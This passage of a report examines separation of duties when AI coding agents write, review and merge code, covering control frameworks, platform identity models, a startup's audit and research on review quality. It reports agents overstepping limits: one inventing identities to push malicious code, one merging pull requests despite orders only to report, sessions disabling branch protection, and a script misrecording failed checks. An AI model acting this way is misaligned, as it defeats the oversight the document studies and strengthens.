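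COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) also leaves much to judgement. It applies the 17 principles of COSO's existing framework, which many US companies use to assess their financial controls, to generative AI. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, companies should set the amount of human review, approval and separation of duties by the risk of each use and by how far the AI's output drives decisions. A change to a help page could then follow different rules from a change to refunds.

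COSO also wants companies to treat generative AI output as claims that need validation, according to Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on applying internal controls to AI*. An AI reviewer's approval is such an output, so COSO's principle implies that someone should check how reliable those approvals are. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes COSO's frameworks, which set authoritative expectations, from guidance like this, which helps companies apply them. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* in May with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. That document is also guidance, so like COSO's, it does not by itself settle whose approval counts.

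Financial firms in the European Union are bound by Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which adds technical detail to DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of the financial sector. Article 17 requires the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them. This separates the approver from the requester, the developer and probably the deployer, but it does not separate the developer from the deployer or the owner of the tests.

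Article 17 refers to functions, so its wording does not require the approver to be human. An AI reviewer might qualify if an independent team owned it and the developers could not change its instructions. If the developers configured the reviewer, the approving function would depend on the function it was meant to check. A supervisor could still ask which person answers for the decision. Article 21 also requires firms to avoid combinations of access rights that could let someone circumvent controls. This requirement covers an administrator who also writes code.

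In an emergency, the regulation lets a firm assess and approve a change after making it, under procedures the firm has set out beforehand. Smaller firms under the simplified regime follow Article 38 (Advisera, *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*), which requires a documented procedure for managing changes but does not repeat Article 17's clause on independent functions.

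SLSA restricts AI approvers the most. At the highest of its four levels for source code, two "trusted persons" must agree to each change in a protected branch, and SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. An AI reviewer may comment, but its approval does not count towards the two. This requirement separates developer from reviewer but does not cover deployment.

The two people can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If the agent uploads the refund code from its own account, two humans must review it, but if Ruth uploads it from hers, only one other human must. Read literally, the rule requires more review when a company records the agent's work openly, which gives teams a reason to hide that work under an engineer's name.

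SLSA makes one exception, which lets a company permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that moves code between repositories or Dependabot, which proposes updates to outside software. The exemption requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or its own code. A coding agent could technically meet that condition, because its program stays the same from one task to the next. But one person can change what it writes with a single prompt, so exempting it would give that person the kind of influence the condition is meant to prevent.

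The payment card standard requires a review of custom software before release, which can be manual, automated or both. If the review is manual, the reviewers must be individuals other than the author, and management must approve the result. Someone with formal responsibility for releases counts as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code. A manual review can therefore divide the roles of developer, reviewer and deployer among three people.

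The conditions about other individuals and management apply only "if manual code reviews are performed". Read literally, this lets a company meet the review requirement with an AI reviewer and no second person, while adding a human reviewer brings more duties. Other parts of the standard narrow this gap. It separates roles between production and pre-production environments so that companies deploy only reviewed and approved changes. Under its access guidance, nobody should control a whole process without an independent checkpoint.

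The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* states that AI systems should not give management-level approvals, because they cannot accept responsibility. AI systems may write, test and deploy software, but a human should remain responsible for overseeing the whole process. They may also provide input to an approval and act once a human has approved. The principles are guidance and do not change the standard's text, but an assessor may well consult them.

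The council does not require a person to approve every action separately. Its example is an AI system that selects and installs software patches. Depending on the risk, a responsible person might approve each patch for each system, or give one blanket approval in advance. A company could treat routine code changes the same way. A person would approve a class of changes and be accountable for it, and an AI reviewer would make the final decision on whether each change belongs to that class. If Ruth both defines the class and instructs the agent that writes the code, one decision-maker again controls the whole change.

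## Accounts and records: showing who decided

Counting decision-makers requires knowing who they are, but a hosting platform can't identify them directly. When someone approves a pull request, GitHub receives a request with a credential, such as an access token, and looks up the account it belongs to. It then checks that the account is allowed to approve the pull request and didn't open it. These checks don't show whether Ruth clicked the button or a program on her laptop sent the same request with her token. Charlie Labs warns users of its coding agent about this limit in *Repo safety*.

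A rule that requires two different accounts is also easy to satisfy by adding an account. A user of Cursor, a coding tool, wanted one automation to approve low-risk pull requests that another had opened, but GitHub refused because both ran under the same bot account. A reply in the forum thread, *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, suggested connecting the user's personal GitHub account, so that the pull request would appear to come from the user and the approval from the bot. GitHub would then accept the approval, even though the same two automations would be doing the same work. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, an agent the institute was testing in July 2026 invented several identities itself to press an open-source maintainer to approve its malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

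### Three ways to give an agent an account

The simplest arrangement is to let the agent work under Ruth's login. Its pull request for the refund code then names Ruth as author, so GitHub will not accept her approval and Daniel has to approve the request instead. This is the right result for code that the agent writes. But when Daniel opens a pull request, Ruth's agent can approve it with her login, and the log will show that she approved it. The agent also gets the rest of Ruth's permissions, just as Amazon's Kiro agent got its operator's. Some tools add a line to each commit that names the agent as co-author, but a missing line doesn't prove that a person wrote the code.

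Alternatively, the agent can have its own account. The company can then tell the agent's work from Ruth's in the log and give the agent fewer permissions than she has. But Ruth can approve code she asked for, unless the platform also records who gave the instruction.

GitHub does this for Copilot, its own coding agent. If a repository requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but their approval does not count towards the required number, so someone else must approve before the merge, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. During the preview, that person could not approve at all, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*. In effect, GitHub treats Ruth as the author even though the record names Copilot. When Copilot runs on a schedule, GitHub attributes the work to whoever created the automation, and that person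 can't approve it.

The rule also applies to Claude and Codex when people start them through GitHub, because GitHub's *About third-party coding agents* places them under the same limits as Copilot. It doesn't apply to an agent that runs on Ruth's computer under her login, because her instruction never passes through GitHub. The ban on approving one's own work still prevents her from approving what that agent writes in her name, but no rule restricts what the agent approves in her name. If Ruth instead uses a chat tool to instruct a bot her company built, GitHub records the bot as the author of the pull request and has no basis for discounting her approval.

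Since September, administrators have been able to let Copilot's code reviewer, rather than a person, be the "someone else" whose approval counts, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. The announcement does not say whether the reviewer can approve pull requests that Copilot itself wrote, so a company that wants two people behind every change should test this before turning the setting on. Copilot's coding agent cannot merge a pull request it wrote, but *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) cites another GitHub page that describes a Copilot session fixing whatever is blocking a pull request and merging it when a user tells it to.

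The third arrangement ties the agent's account to the person who instructed it. GitLab (2025) introduced this as composite identity. The agent has a service account, a login for software, but each access token also carries the ID of the person who started the task. GitLab allows an action only if both the service account and the person have access. If Ruth cannot open the payroll project, an agent working for her cannot open it either, even if its own account could. Where their roles differ, the more restrictive one applies, according to GitLab's user documentation, *Composite identity*.

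GitLab names Ruth as the author of the resulting merge request, its term for a pull request. GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a page for its developers, explains that if the service account were the author, Ruth could approve the change herself. For compliance purposes, GitLab considers prompting an AI system to write code equivalent to writing it.

The agent still appears in the record. Git stores two names with each commit, an author who wrote the change and a committer who added it to the repository. When the agent pushes a commit, GitLab records the agent's service account as the author and Ruth as the committer. An optional setting bars committers from approving. From version 19.3, the audit log also describes the service account as acting "on behalf of" Ruth.

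| Set-up | Author of the pull request | Who can supply the required approval | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses Ruth's account | Ruth | Daniel, or an agent with Daniel's login | Ruth, whether she or the agent acted |
| Agent has its own account | The agent | Daniel, and also Ruth unless the platform excludes her | The agent, and Ruth only if the platform stores who instructed it |
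| Agent's account is tied to Ruth | Ruth | Daniel, or an agent with Daniel's login | The agent, acting for Ruth |

Composite identity has gaps too. GitLab bans self-approval by default, but the author can override the ban on a single merge request unless the project prevents it (GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*). GitLab is also less strict than GitHub about scheduled automations. They run with no human user, so the service account is both author and committer, and the author check does not stop the engineer who set up the schedule from approving the merge request.

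These differences make the author field hard to interpret. *Where Accountability Lives* found that agent providers attribute the same kind of record in opposite ways, even on one platform, so an auditor has to know which tool produced a pull request before concluding anything from the name on it. In all three set-ups, Daniel's approval shows only that someone or something used his account.

### The Bashi AI audit

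In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) measured how much that matters at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' financial documents. Manji is the company's technical lead. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protected those documents, so it was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of a service provider's controls over customer data. Under SOC 2, a company should authorise, test and approve changes, but it does not have to involve a second person. Bashi AI chose to use approval by someone other than the author as its evidence.

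The engineering team had three people, with Manji as lead and two engineers. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in parallel, all using Manji's own GitHub account. That account could open, approve and merge pull requests, and change the rules protecting the main code. One session coordinated the work and ran the merges. Another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, usually through a script that first confirmed every automated check had passed.

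Manji collected all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. A bot that updates outside software opened 63 of them. Manji linked 657 of the others to agents, 229 because they carried an explicit marker and 428 because they came from the lead's account without a marker. Session transcripts were available to test the inference for 342 of those 428, and in 330 cases they contained the command that opened the pull request.

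The study then put two questions to the data. To find out who had acted, Manji searched about 2,240 saved transcripts for approval and merge commands and matched them to events on GitHub. A hand check of 30 matches found one error. To find out whether the approval rule had held, Manji tested each merge against two conditions:

1. An account other than the author's had approved the exact version that was merged, before the merge, and the approval still stood.
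2. The required CI check had passed on that same version, and had finished before the merge.

This test uses stored records and does not assume that GitHub enforced anything, so it also finds merges made while enforcement was off. The results, without the bot's pull requests, differ greatly between periods:

| Period | State of the rule | Merges | Met both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | Administrators could merge without approval | 391 | 103 |
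| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | In force, but switched off around individual merges | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October | In force throughout | 273 | 267 |

In the enforced period, all 263 merges into the main code met both conditions. The six failures were merges into working branches, which the rule did not cover. Judging by GitHub's records alone, the control appears to have started working.

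In the gated phase, Manji's term for the transition and enforced periods together, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests other than the bot's. The transcripts show, however, that an agent session submitted each of these approvals. Of the 263 merges into the main code in the enforced period, 71 (27%) rested only on such an approval. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried the markers of an engineer's agent. For these 57, GitHub showed one person approving another's work, although one agent had worked on the code and another had submitted the approval.

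Manji decided to accept some of these 71 changes, and a session passed the decision on. For others, Manji left the decision to a session, with instructions to review the code critically. Nobody recorded which were which, and both produce the same approval on GitHub. The transcripts contain the session's review but do not show whether Manji read the change. So no record shows who decided to accept each change, and acceptance is the step that separation of duties concerns. GitHub has described the pull request as an audit log under which nothing ships until a person is willing to own it, but the person's name on each of these approvals at Bashi AI does not establish that a person made the decision.

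If an agent counts as part of whoever controls its instructions, the 71 merges still involved two parties, with an engineer responsible for the change and Manji for the approval. That gives some protection against a dishonest engineer, who could not instruct the lead's sessions, but much less against someone who gains control of the lead's account. Every change to the protection rules that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session using that account. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session reversed this, and nine pull requests were merged before enforcement resumed. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later.

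The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but they are not a human-only comparison group. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer reported that review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then the engineer checks the findings and decides what to post. If that account is accurate, a human makes the decision, but GitHub's record of it looks the same as for the lead's 86.

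Instructions did little to make up for the shared login. In August, one session started another agent for research and explicitly told it to report and take no action. That agent merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team found out from a routine query. By 8 October, Manji had written 45 standing corrections for later sessions to read. Only three were fully enforced by a technical mechanism, and 35 existed only as text.

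An episode on 14 October shows how a log can mislead even when nobody breaks a rule. Agents had divided a redesign into eight pull requests, each building on the one before, and an engineer had approved all eight. An agent then merged the upper seven down into the first in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request below it, so six of the merges relied on approvals of an older version and happened before any check had started on the new one. The combined change did get a fresh approval and a passing check before it entered the main code. But the history shows the technical lead, rather than the agent, making seven merges, six of them on outdated approvals.

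The study covers one startup, three people and two weeks of full enforcement. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record, managed the two engineers who answered the survey, and wrote the paper with Claude's help. GitHub's audit log was not available through the API on the company's plan, so the history of rule changes comes from transcripts and from a change log that agents helped write. The transcripts will stay private, so outsiders cannot check them. For these reasons, the 27% cannot be used to estimate the rate at other companies. The missing record of who decided, however, results from how GitHub stores an approval, so any team that lets agents approve through people's logins will have the same gap unless it keeps some further record.

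### What an auditor needs to see

Auditors ask whether a control would prevent the harm if it worked as intended, and whether it worked that way throughout the period under review. In SOC 2, a Type I report covers the design on a given date, while a Type II report also covers operation over a period, usually several months. Controls have to be active from the first day of that period, as freeCodeCamp's *The Complete SOC 2 Type II Implementation Guide for Engineers* advises. A screenshot of Bashi AI's settings on 16 October would be evidence of the control's design, but it would not show that agents had switched the same rule on, off and on again one afternoon in September.

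Evidence of operation has to cover every change released in the period. For each change, the auditor needs the version the reviewer approved, the version that was merged, and the times of the approval, the check and the merge. The auditor also needs a history of changes to the rules, showing who made each one and why. Much of this is easy to collect. Manji's test needed roughly a thousand read-only requests to GitHub for 786 pull requests, so a company could run it every night. The backup company Rewind worked with its SOC 2 auditor on a tool that scans a chosen period's pull requests, because its emergency procedure allows changes with fewer reviews than usual (Rewind's *Continuous Code Auditing for SOC 2 Compliance*).

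The source of the evidence matters as well. On 1 October, Bashi AI's merge script read a summary status instead of the required check and recorded four merges as passing. Three of them had failed, and the fourth had no check that started before the merge. An auditor who relied on the change log would have accepted all four. Approvals can also mislead. One engineer approved two pull requests on condition that a related fix was made, but GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix. A reviewer whose approval is conditional should request changes instead.

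Whether Bashi AI's control operated depends on how the company words it. If the control requires another account to approve each change, it operated on all 263 merges into the main code. If it requires a second person to judge each change, evidence is missing for at least 71 merges, and the design was flawed anyway because an agent could give the approval. By mid-October, 43 of the 71 had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to look. The auditor would probably mistake the approvals on these changes for the technical lead's own, so the company plans to disclose the practice. No auditor has tested the evidence yet.

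Better agent logs would close part of the gap. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists fields that mark an action as an agent's, identify the session and name the person who started it. Enterprise owners can search these events for only 180 days, so a company has to export them regularly to cover a yearlong audit period. The events do not include the conversation with the agent. GitHub says administrators can review session transcripts from the last 28 days, and that since July a preview feature can stream prompts, responses and tool calls to a company's own log store (*Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, 2026).

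An auditor with the prompts could distinguish "approve Daniel's invoice change, I've read it" from "approve anything that passes the tests". The first doesn't prove that Ruth read the code, but it shows that she made the decision. Bashi AI's transcripts were not enough for this, and Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days. Logs also have gaps. For example, GitLab's record of requests by agents omits Git operations such as copying a whole repository.

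Signed records protect against tampering. GitHub signs Copilot's commits, so anyone can verify that Copilot made them and that nobody has altered them since, and each commit message links to the session log. But a signature proves only which key was used, so an agent that can use Ruth's key can sign as Ruth. A signature also helps little if the agent writes and signs its own note saying that Ruth approved. Manji argues that a record of a decision carries weight only if it comes through a channel that the agent cannot use.

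Separate credentials provide such a channel, and they prevent some of the harm as well as documenting it. Each agent gets its own account, which can't change the rules, and people keep the logins they approve with where agents can't reach them. On GitHub, the rule that counts approvals must also count only people's, because the permission to open pull requests lets an account submit reviews too. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends requiring approval from code owners, the accounts listed as responsible for particular files, and making sure that every code owner is a person. Since February, GitHub has also let companies require approval from a named team, which they can limit to people (GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026)).

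A rule that only people can approve changes still lets Ruth approve what she told the company's own bot to write. The company also has to prevent whoever instructed the agent from approving the change. It can use agents for which the platform enforces this, or it can record the requester on each pull request and check before the merge that the approver is someone else. The agent must not be able to edit that record. In a team of three, excluding the requester leaves two people who can approve, and both need time to read the change.

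## Human review of agent-written code

Careful code review takes engineers away from other work, so a company needs to know what it gains from the review. Researchers studied this question for human-written code long before coding agents existed, but never reached a firm answer.

### Evidence from human-written code

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component, they compared the number of defects found after release with review coverage (the share of changes that anyone reviewed) and participation (how involved reviewers were). Low coverage was associated with up to two additional defects in a component, and low participation with up to five.

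The result has not replicated well. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the analysis on the same Qt data and then on data from Google's Chrome browser. Models without review measures fitted the defect data as well as models with them, or better. The apparent effect of review also varied between releases and with the choice of other variables. Past defects, the size of the code and who wrote it were much more consistent predictors.

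Krutauz and colleagues suggest that the original link between thin review and defects appeared because changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files that already had many defects, and such files continue to have them. Thin review may therefore be a sign of defect-prone code rather than a cause of defects. This doesn't make review useless. Chrome requires a review of every change, so it offers little evidence on what happens without one. Defect counts are also a poor guide to misuse, since most defects are accidents.

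Finding defects is also only part of what reviewers do. Bacchelli and Bird reported in 2013 that it was a main reason for reviewing code, according to *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018). But they also found that reviewers struggled most with understanding the change in front of them, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out. Comments on agents' code are similarly mixed. Haider and Zimmermann examined 19,450 of them and found that reviewers often raised documentation, style, testing and security as well as whether the code worked, according to Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*

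### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Most studies of agents' pull requests use AIDev, a public dataset collected from GitHub. Its most detailed part covers 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened by July 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars. OpenAI's Codex opened 65% of them. Because these studies share data, their findings cannot independently confirm one another.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of pull requests opened by agents. Agents alone reviewed another 23%, and a person visibly took part in reviewing only 16%. The study counted a silent approval as no review, so people may have reviewed more than these figures show. In repositories where both people and agents opened pull requests, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's.

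In those shared repositories, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 2% of those on people's pull requests. An engineer who spends the review steering an agent is partly developing the code under review.

Human review of agents' code later became more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 public repositories until February 2026. The share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for pull requests written by people. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. This suggests that teams chose what to review based on risk, though leaving tests unreviewed is questionable when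 the agent also wrote the code.

Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part. The table gives the average across projects for merged pull requests:

| Who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No person | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

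The 34.5% is higher than the recent 12% because it covers the whole period and gives every project equal weight.

If the agent counts as the author, the person who started the agent can count as an independent reviewer. By that measure, 65.5% of agents' pull requests had at least one reviewer other than the author, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent is treated as that person's tool, the figure for agents drops to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The lower figure is the right one for misuse because it counts decision-makers rather than accounts, but review by the person who started the agent still has some value for catching honest errors.

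Amplifying put independent review at 44% in July and August 2026. Such review may have become more common since the earlier study, but the two studies chose their repositories differently. Some of the fall to 12% could also come from agents approving changes under people's logins, as they did at Bashi AI.

Agents' changes also merge faster than people's. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, their median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, while the median for people's changes rose from about five hours to eight. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), which uses the AIDev dataset, reports that the median time to a decision varies by agent, from under one hour for Codex to 9 hours for Devin and 13 for GitHub's Copilot. These figures don't measure reading time, because a pull request can wait overnight and then get two minutes of attention.

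Comment counts are no more reliable. Half of agents' pull requests in Agarwal and colleagues' study had no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that four of five agents received more comments on average than people did. Both could be true if a minority of agents' pull requests attract very long discussions. Agents may also write much of that discussion themselves. In the repositories that Duma and colleagues compared, they wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests.

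### What happens after the merge

If reviewers were letting through a great deal of bad code, teams should later have to undo it. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged changes from AIDev for 90 days:

| Author | Median lines changed | Revert rate within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
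| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |
| People | 52 | 11.5% |

Only Codex and Devin have revert rates that differ from people's by more than chance would easily explain. The agents are also early versions, and the rate for Claude Code is based on 267 merged changes. Kraishan identified reverts from commit messages in the history of the file that each change altered most. This method misses faulty code that developers rewrote without reverting it, and it may count reverts of other changes to the same file. A revert rate is also narrower than a change failure rate, the share of deployments that cause a fault needing a fix or rollback.

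An agent's record after the merge also depends on its mix of tasks, so one that mostly gets easy work will look reliable. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that 84% of agents' documentation changes were merged, but only 55% of their performance improvements.

For the same reason, these rates don't show what review contributes. Kraishan found review records for 5% of Codex's pull requests and 51% of Copilot's, yet Codex had the lower revert rate. People probably gave Codex simpler tasks and focused their reviews on harder changes. Much the same problem undermined the Qt result.

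Findings differ on how long agents' code lasts. Rahman and Shihab found that developers modified it less often than human code, according to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), while a study cited in *Will It Survive?* (2026) found similar rates of removal. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that the result depends on the measure used. Both earlier studies found more corrections to agents' code, which suggests that some faults got past whatever review took place.

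### Why approval becomes a formality

The simplest reason is that the approver has too little time to read the changes. Krutauz and colleagues classed a review as rushed if it went faster than 200 lines an hour. At that speed, the approver with six minutes for each change can read 20 lines. The median human change in Kraishan's data, at 52 lines, would take 16 minutes, and Claude Code's median of 495 lines would take two and a half hours. Reading forty changes of 52 lines each would take more than ten hours a day. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, but the approver could not keep up even at twice that speed.

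At Bashi AI, weekly merges rose from 45 before 28 September to 129 afterwards, and two engineers gave most of the approvals. Reviewers requested changes on 18 of the 344 pull requests merged in the later period, or 5.2%. That rate could mean the code was good or reviewers read it lightly, and Manji does not claim to know which.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. More than half had trouble reviewing large changes, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Half of the respondents both said agents had reduced their workload and rated at least five supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding.

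Plausible code is a particular problem because reviewers treat untidiness as a warning sign. In the articles and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, developers describe approving polished code faster, and struggling to judge code when nobody can explain why it is written that way. For example, if an agent sets a constant named "standard billing month" to 30, the resulting fault in February could look like company policy. These accounts are practitioners' opinions, and Agarwal and colleagues offer the explanations they draw from them as hypotheses to test. But they also found developers who read AI code more sceptically than a colleague's.

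Habit may add to the problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used AIDev to study 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. It compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth. The approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rate for pull requests written by people did not rise over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

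Reviewers may have had good reason to approve more, because the agents improved during 2025 and their users may have learned which tasks to give them. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they did not measure code quality directly. They favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but better code would also need fewer comments. Only 52% of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found that approval rose with experience, but did not find the low-effort comments that were expected to accompany habituation.

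These results and Agarwal and colleagues' finding that review is becoming more common can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. A team can start reviewing nearly every change its agents make while its regular reviewers become easier to satisfy. Counting approvals would then make the control look stronger even though each approval had become weaker evidence that a change was sound.

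### Approving what the agent does

While working on the refund change, a coding agent may ask Ruth for permission to run a command, read a file of passwords or install outside software. The command could delete data or send customer records elsewhere without leaving any trace in the pull request that Daniel later reviews. The person who approves these actions is usually the person who instructed the agent, so a company can have a separate code reviewer and still have only one person overseeing the agent's actions.

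Wu and colleagues asked respondents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the less careful code reviewers, a difference that could be due to chance. The shares for individual actions were lower, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The 61% therefore doesn't mean that most careful reviewers approve dangerous commands without close review.

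Knowing about the risks did not seem to make respondents review actions more closely. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Respondents who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check actions less.

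The answers are self-reports from people recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site. Wu and colleagues rejected 380 of the 583 submissions, mostly because respondents finished suspiciously fast. The percentages may therefore not hold for developers in general. The finding of no clear link between reviewing code and reviewing actions is more useful, because it comes from comparing habits within the same sample.

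### Making review worth the time

One response is to stop requiring human review for most changes. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every stated goal of review faster than people can. It would keep human oversight for lasting design decisions, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. How well AI review can replace human review for catching errors depends on which errors AI reviewers find. Replacing human reviewers would still leave open who should check the person controlling the agents.

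Accounts from two engineers at Bashi AI give some support to a narrower role for people. Both told Manji that review helped when they tested a change against something outside the code. One found a test that failed in three of five runs on a local machine although CI had passed. The other mentioned trying boundary values, which for the refund code would include a cancellation in February. They thought review added little when they repeated what CI had shown or only read the changed lines. Two engineers are a very small sample, and an agent could run many of the same checks. Still, a reviewer with 20 minutes would probably do better to try three awkward cancellations than to skim 500 lines.

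Limiting the size of pull requests makes human review easier. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping agents' changes small enough to review. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which larger changes merged less often and met more friction in review, whichever agent wrote them. Larger changes often involve harder tasks too, so splitting one up may help less than these results suggest.

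Limiting the size of each change does not limit the total amount of code. At Bashi AI, an engineer approved all eight parts of a redesign within ten minutes, though the engineer may have read them earlier with the help of agents. Together they came to 1,325 lines across 56 files. A company that sets a size limit therefore also needs to limit how many changes one person approves in a day and have someone check how the parts work together.

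A second reviewer is most useful for choices that the agent might otherwise make unnoticed. Cheong and colleagues give the examples of how long to keep users' data and whether to log personal details. In the billing change, such choices would include where refunds go when a card has expired. The company can list these subjects in advance and require someone other than the requester to answer a specific question about each. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 50% already required additional human review for high-risk changes. This review depends on somebody recognising the choice. If the agent decides which changes to flag, a manipulated agent can leave one out, so changes to listed files and functions should also trigger review, and the agent should not be able to remove items from that list.

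Whoever submits the code can also do more to make review easier. The 239 practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed wanted pull requests to have a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence beyond passing CI, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge. They did not reject pull requests merely because AI had written them. A stated reason spares the reviewer from reconstructing the purpose of the change. The wish for a responsible person fits the finding in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) that developers keep accountability with people as agents take on more of the work. But an agent can also write a convincing rationale, so the reviewer should ask the responsible engineer at least one question that the description doesn't answer.

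Yu and colleagues propose countering habit by rotating reviewers and having someone re-examine changes from anyone with a long run of approvals. No trial evidence supports either remedy. Rotation also makes collusion harder, as Clark and Wilson's random selection does, but the next reviewer may know less about billing, and a team of three has hardly anyone to rotate. Re-examining a random sample of approved changes suits a small team better, and it would show whether reviewers were missing faults or approving more often because the code had improved.

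Asking people to approve more of an agent's actions could make their review worse. Wu and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them. They also cite Claude Code records in which experienced users let more actions through automatically but interrupted the agent more often, so fewer requests need not mean less supervision. Companies can prevent the most harmful actions by withholding passwords and production access from agents, and request approval only for the few commands that could destroy something.

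The second reviewer should see a record of what the agent ran alongside the code it wrote. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents logged or audited agents' actions. For the refund change, Daniel would not need to read every command, but he should be able to see whether the agent opened the customer database or contacted an unfamiliar website and, if so, ask Ruth why before he approves the change.

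## AI reviewers of AI-written code

By May 2026, agents took part in more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026). An AI reviewer can read every line of 40 changes a day, which an engineer with four hours cannot. But its review adds little if it misses the same faults as the agent that wrote the code.

### The chance that both reviewers miss a defect

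Suppose one reviewer misses a share p1 of all defects and another misses a share p2. The chance that both miss a given defect is

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

where ρ (rho) is the correlation of their errors. It is 0 if a miss by one reviewer says nothing about the other, and 1 if they always miss the same defects.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the chance that both miss is the average of the two numbers' product, which equals p1·p2 plus the covariance of the two numbers. That covariance is ρ times the product of their standard deviations, and a number that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

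If each reviewer misses 40% of defects, p1·p2 is 0.16 and the square root is 0.24:

| ρ | Both miss | Of the defects one reviewer misses, the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | None |

The last column is the best guide when one agent reviews another's work, because the author has already missed any defect that remains in a pull request. A reviewer that catches 60% of defects in general may catch only 30% of the ones this author misses.

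Errors can be correlated even if neither reviewer influences the other. Suppose a model can never detect 30 out of 100 bugs, and has a six in seven chance of catching each of the other 70 on each run. The first run finds 60 bugs on average, a second adds about nine, and a third adds about one. The other 30 remain however often the company repeats the review. The correlation ρ between the errors of two runs is about 0.64.

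### Independent work that fails in the same places

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1970s, researchers proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote. Reliability estimates for this approach often assumed that the versions failed independently.

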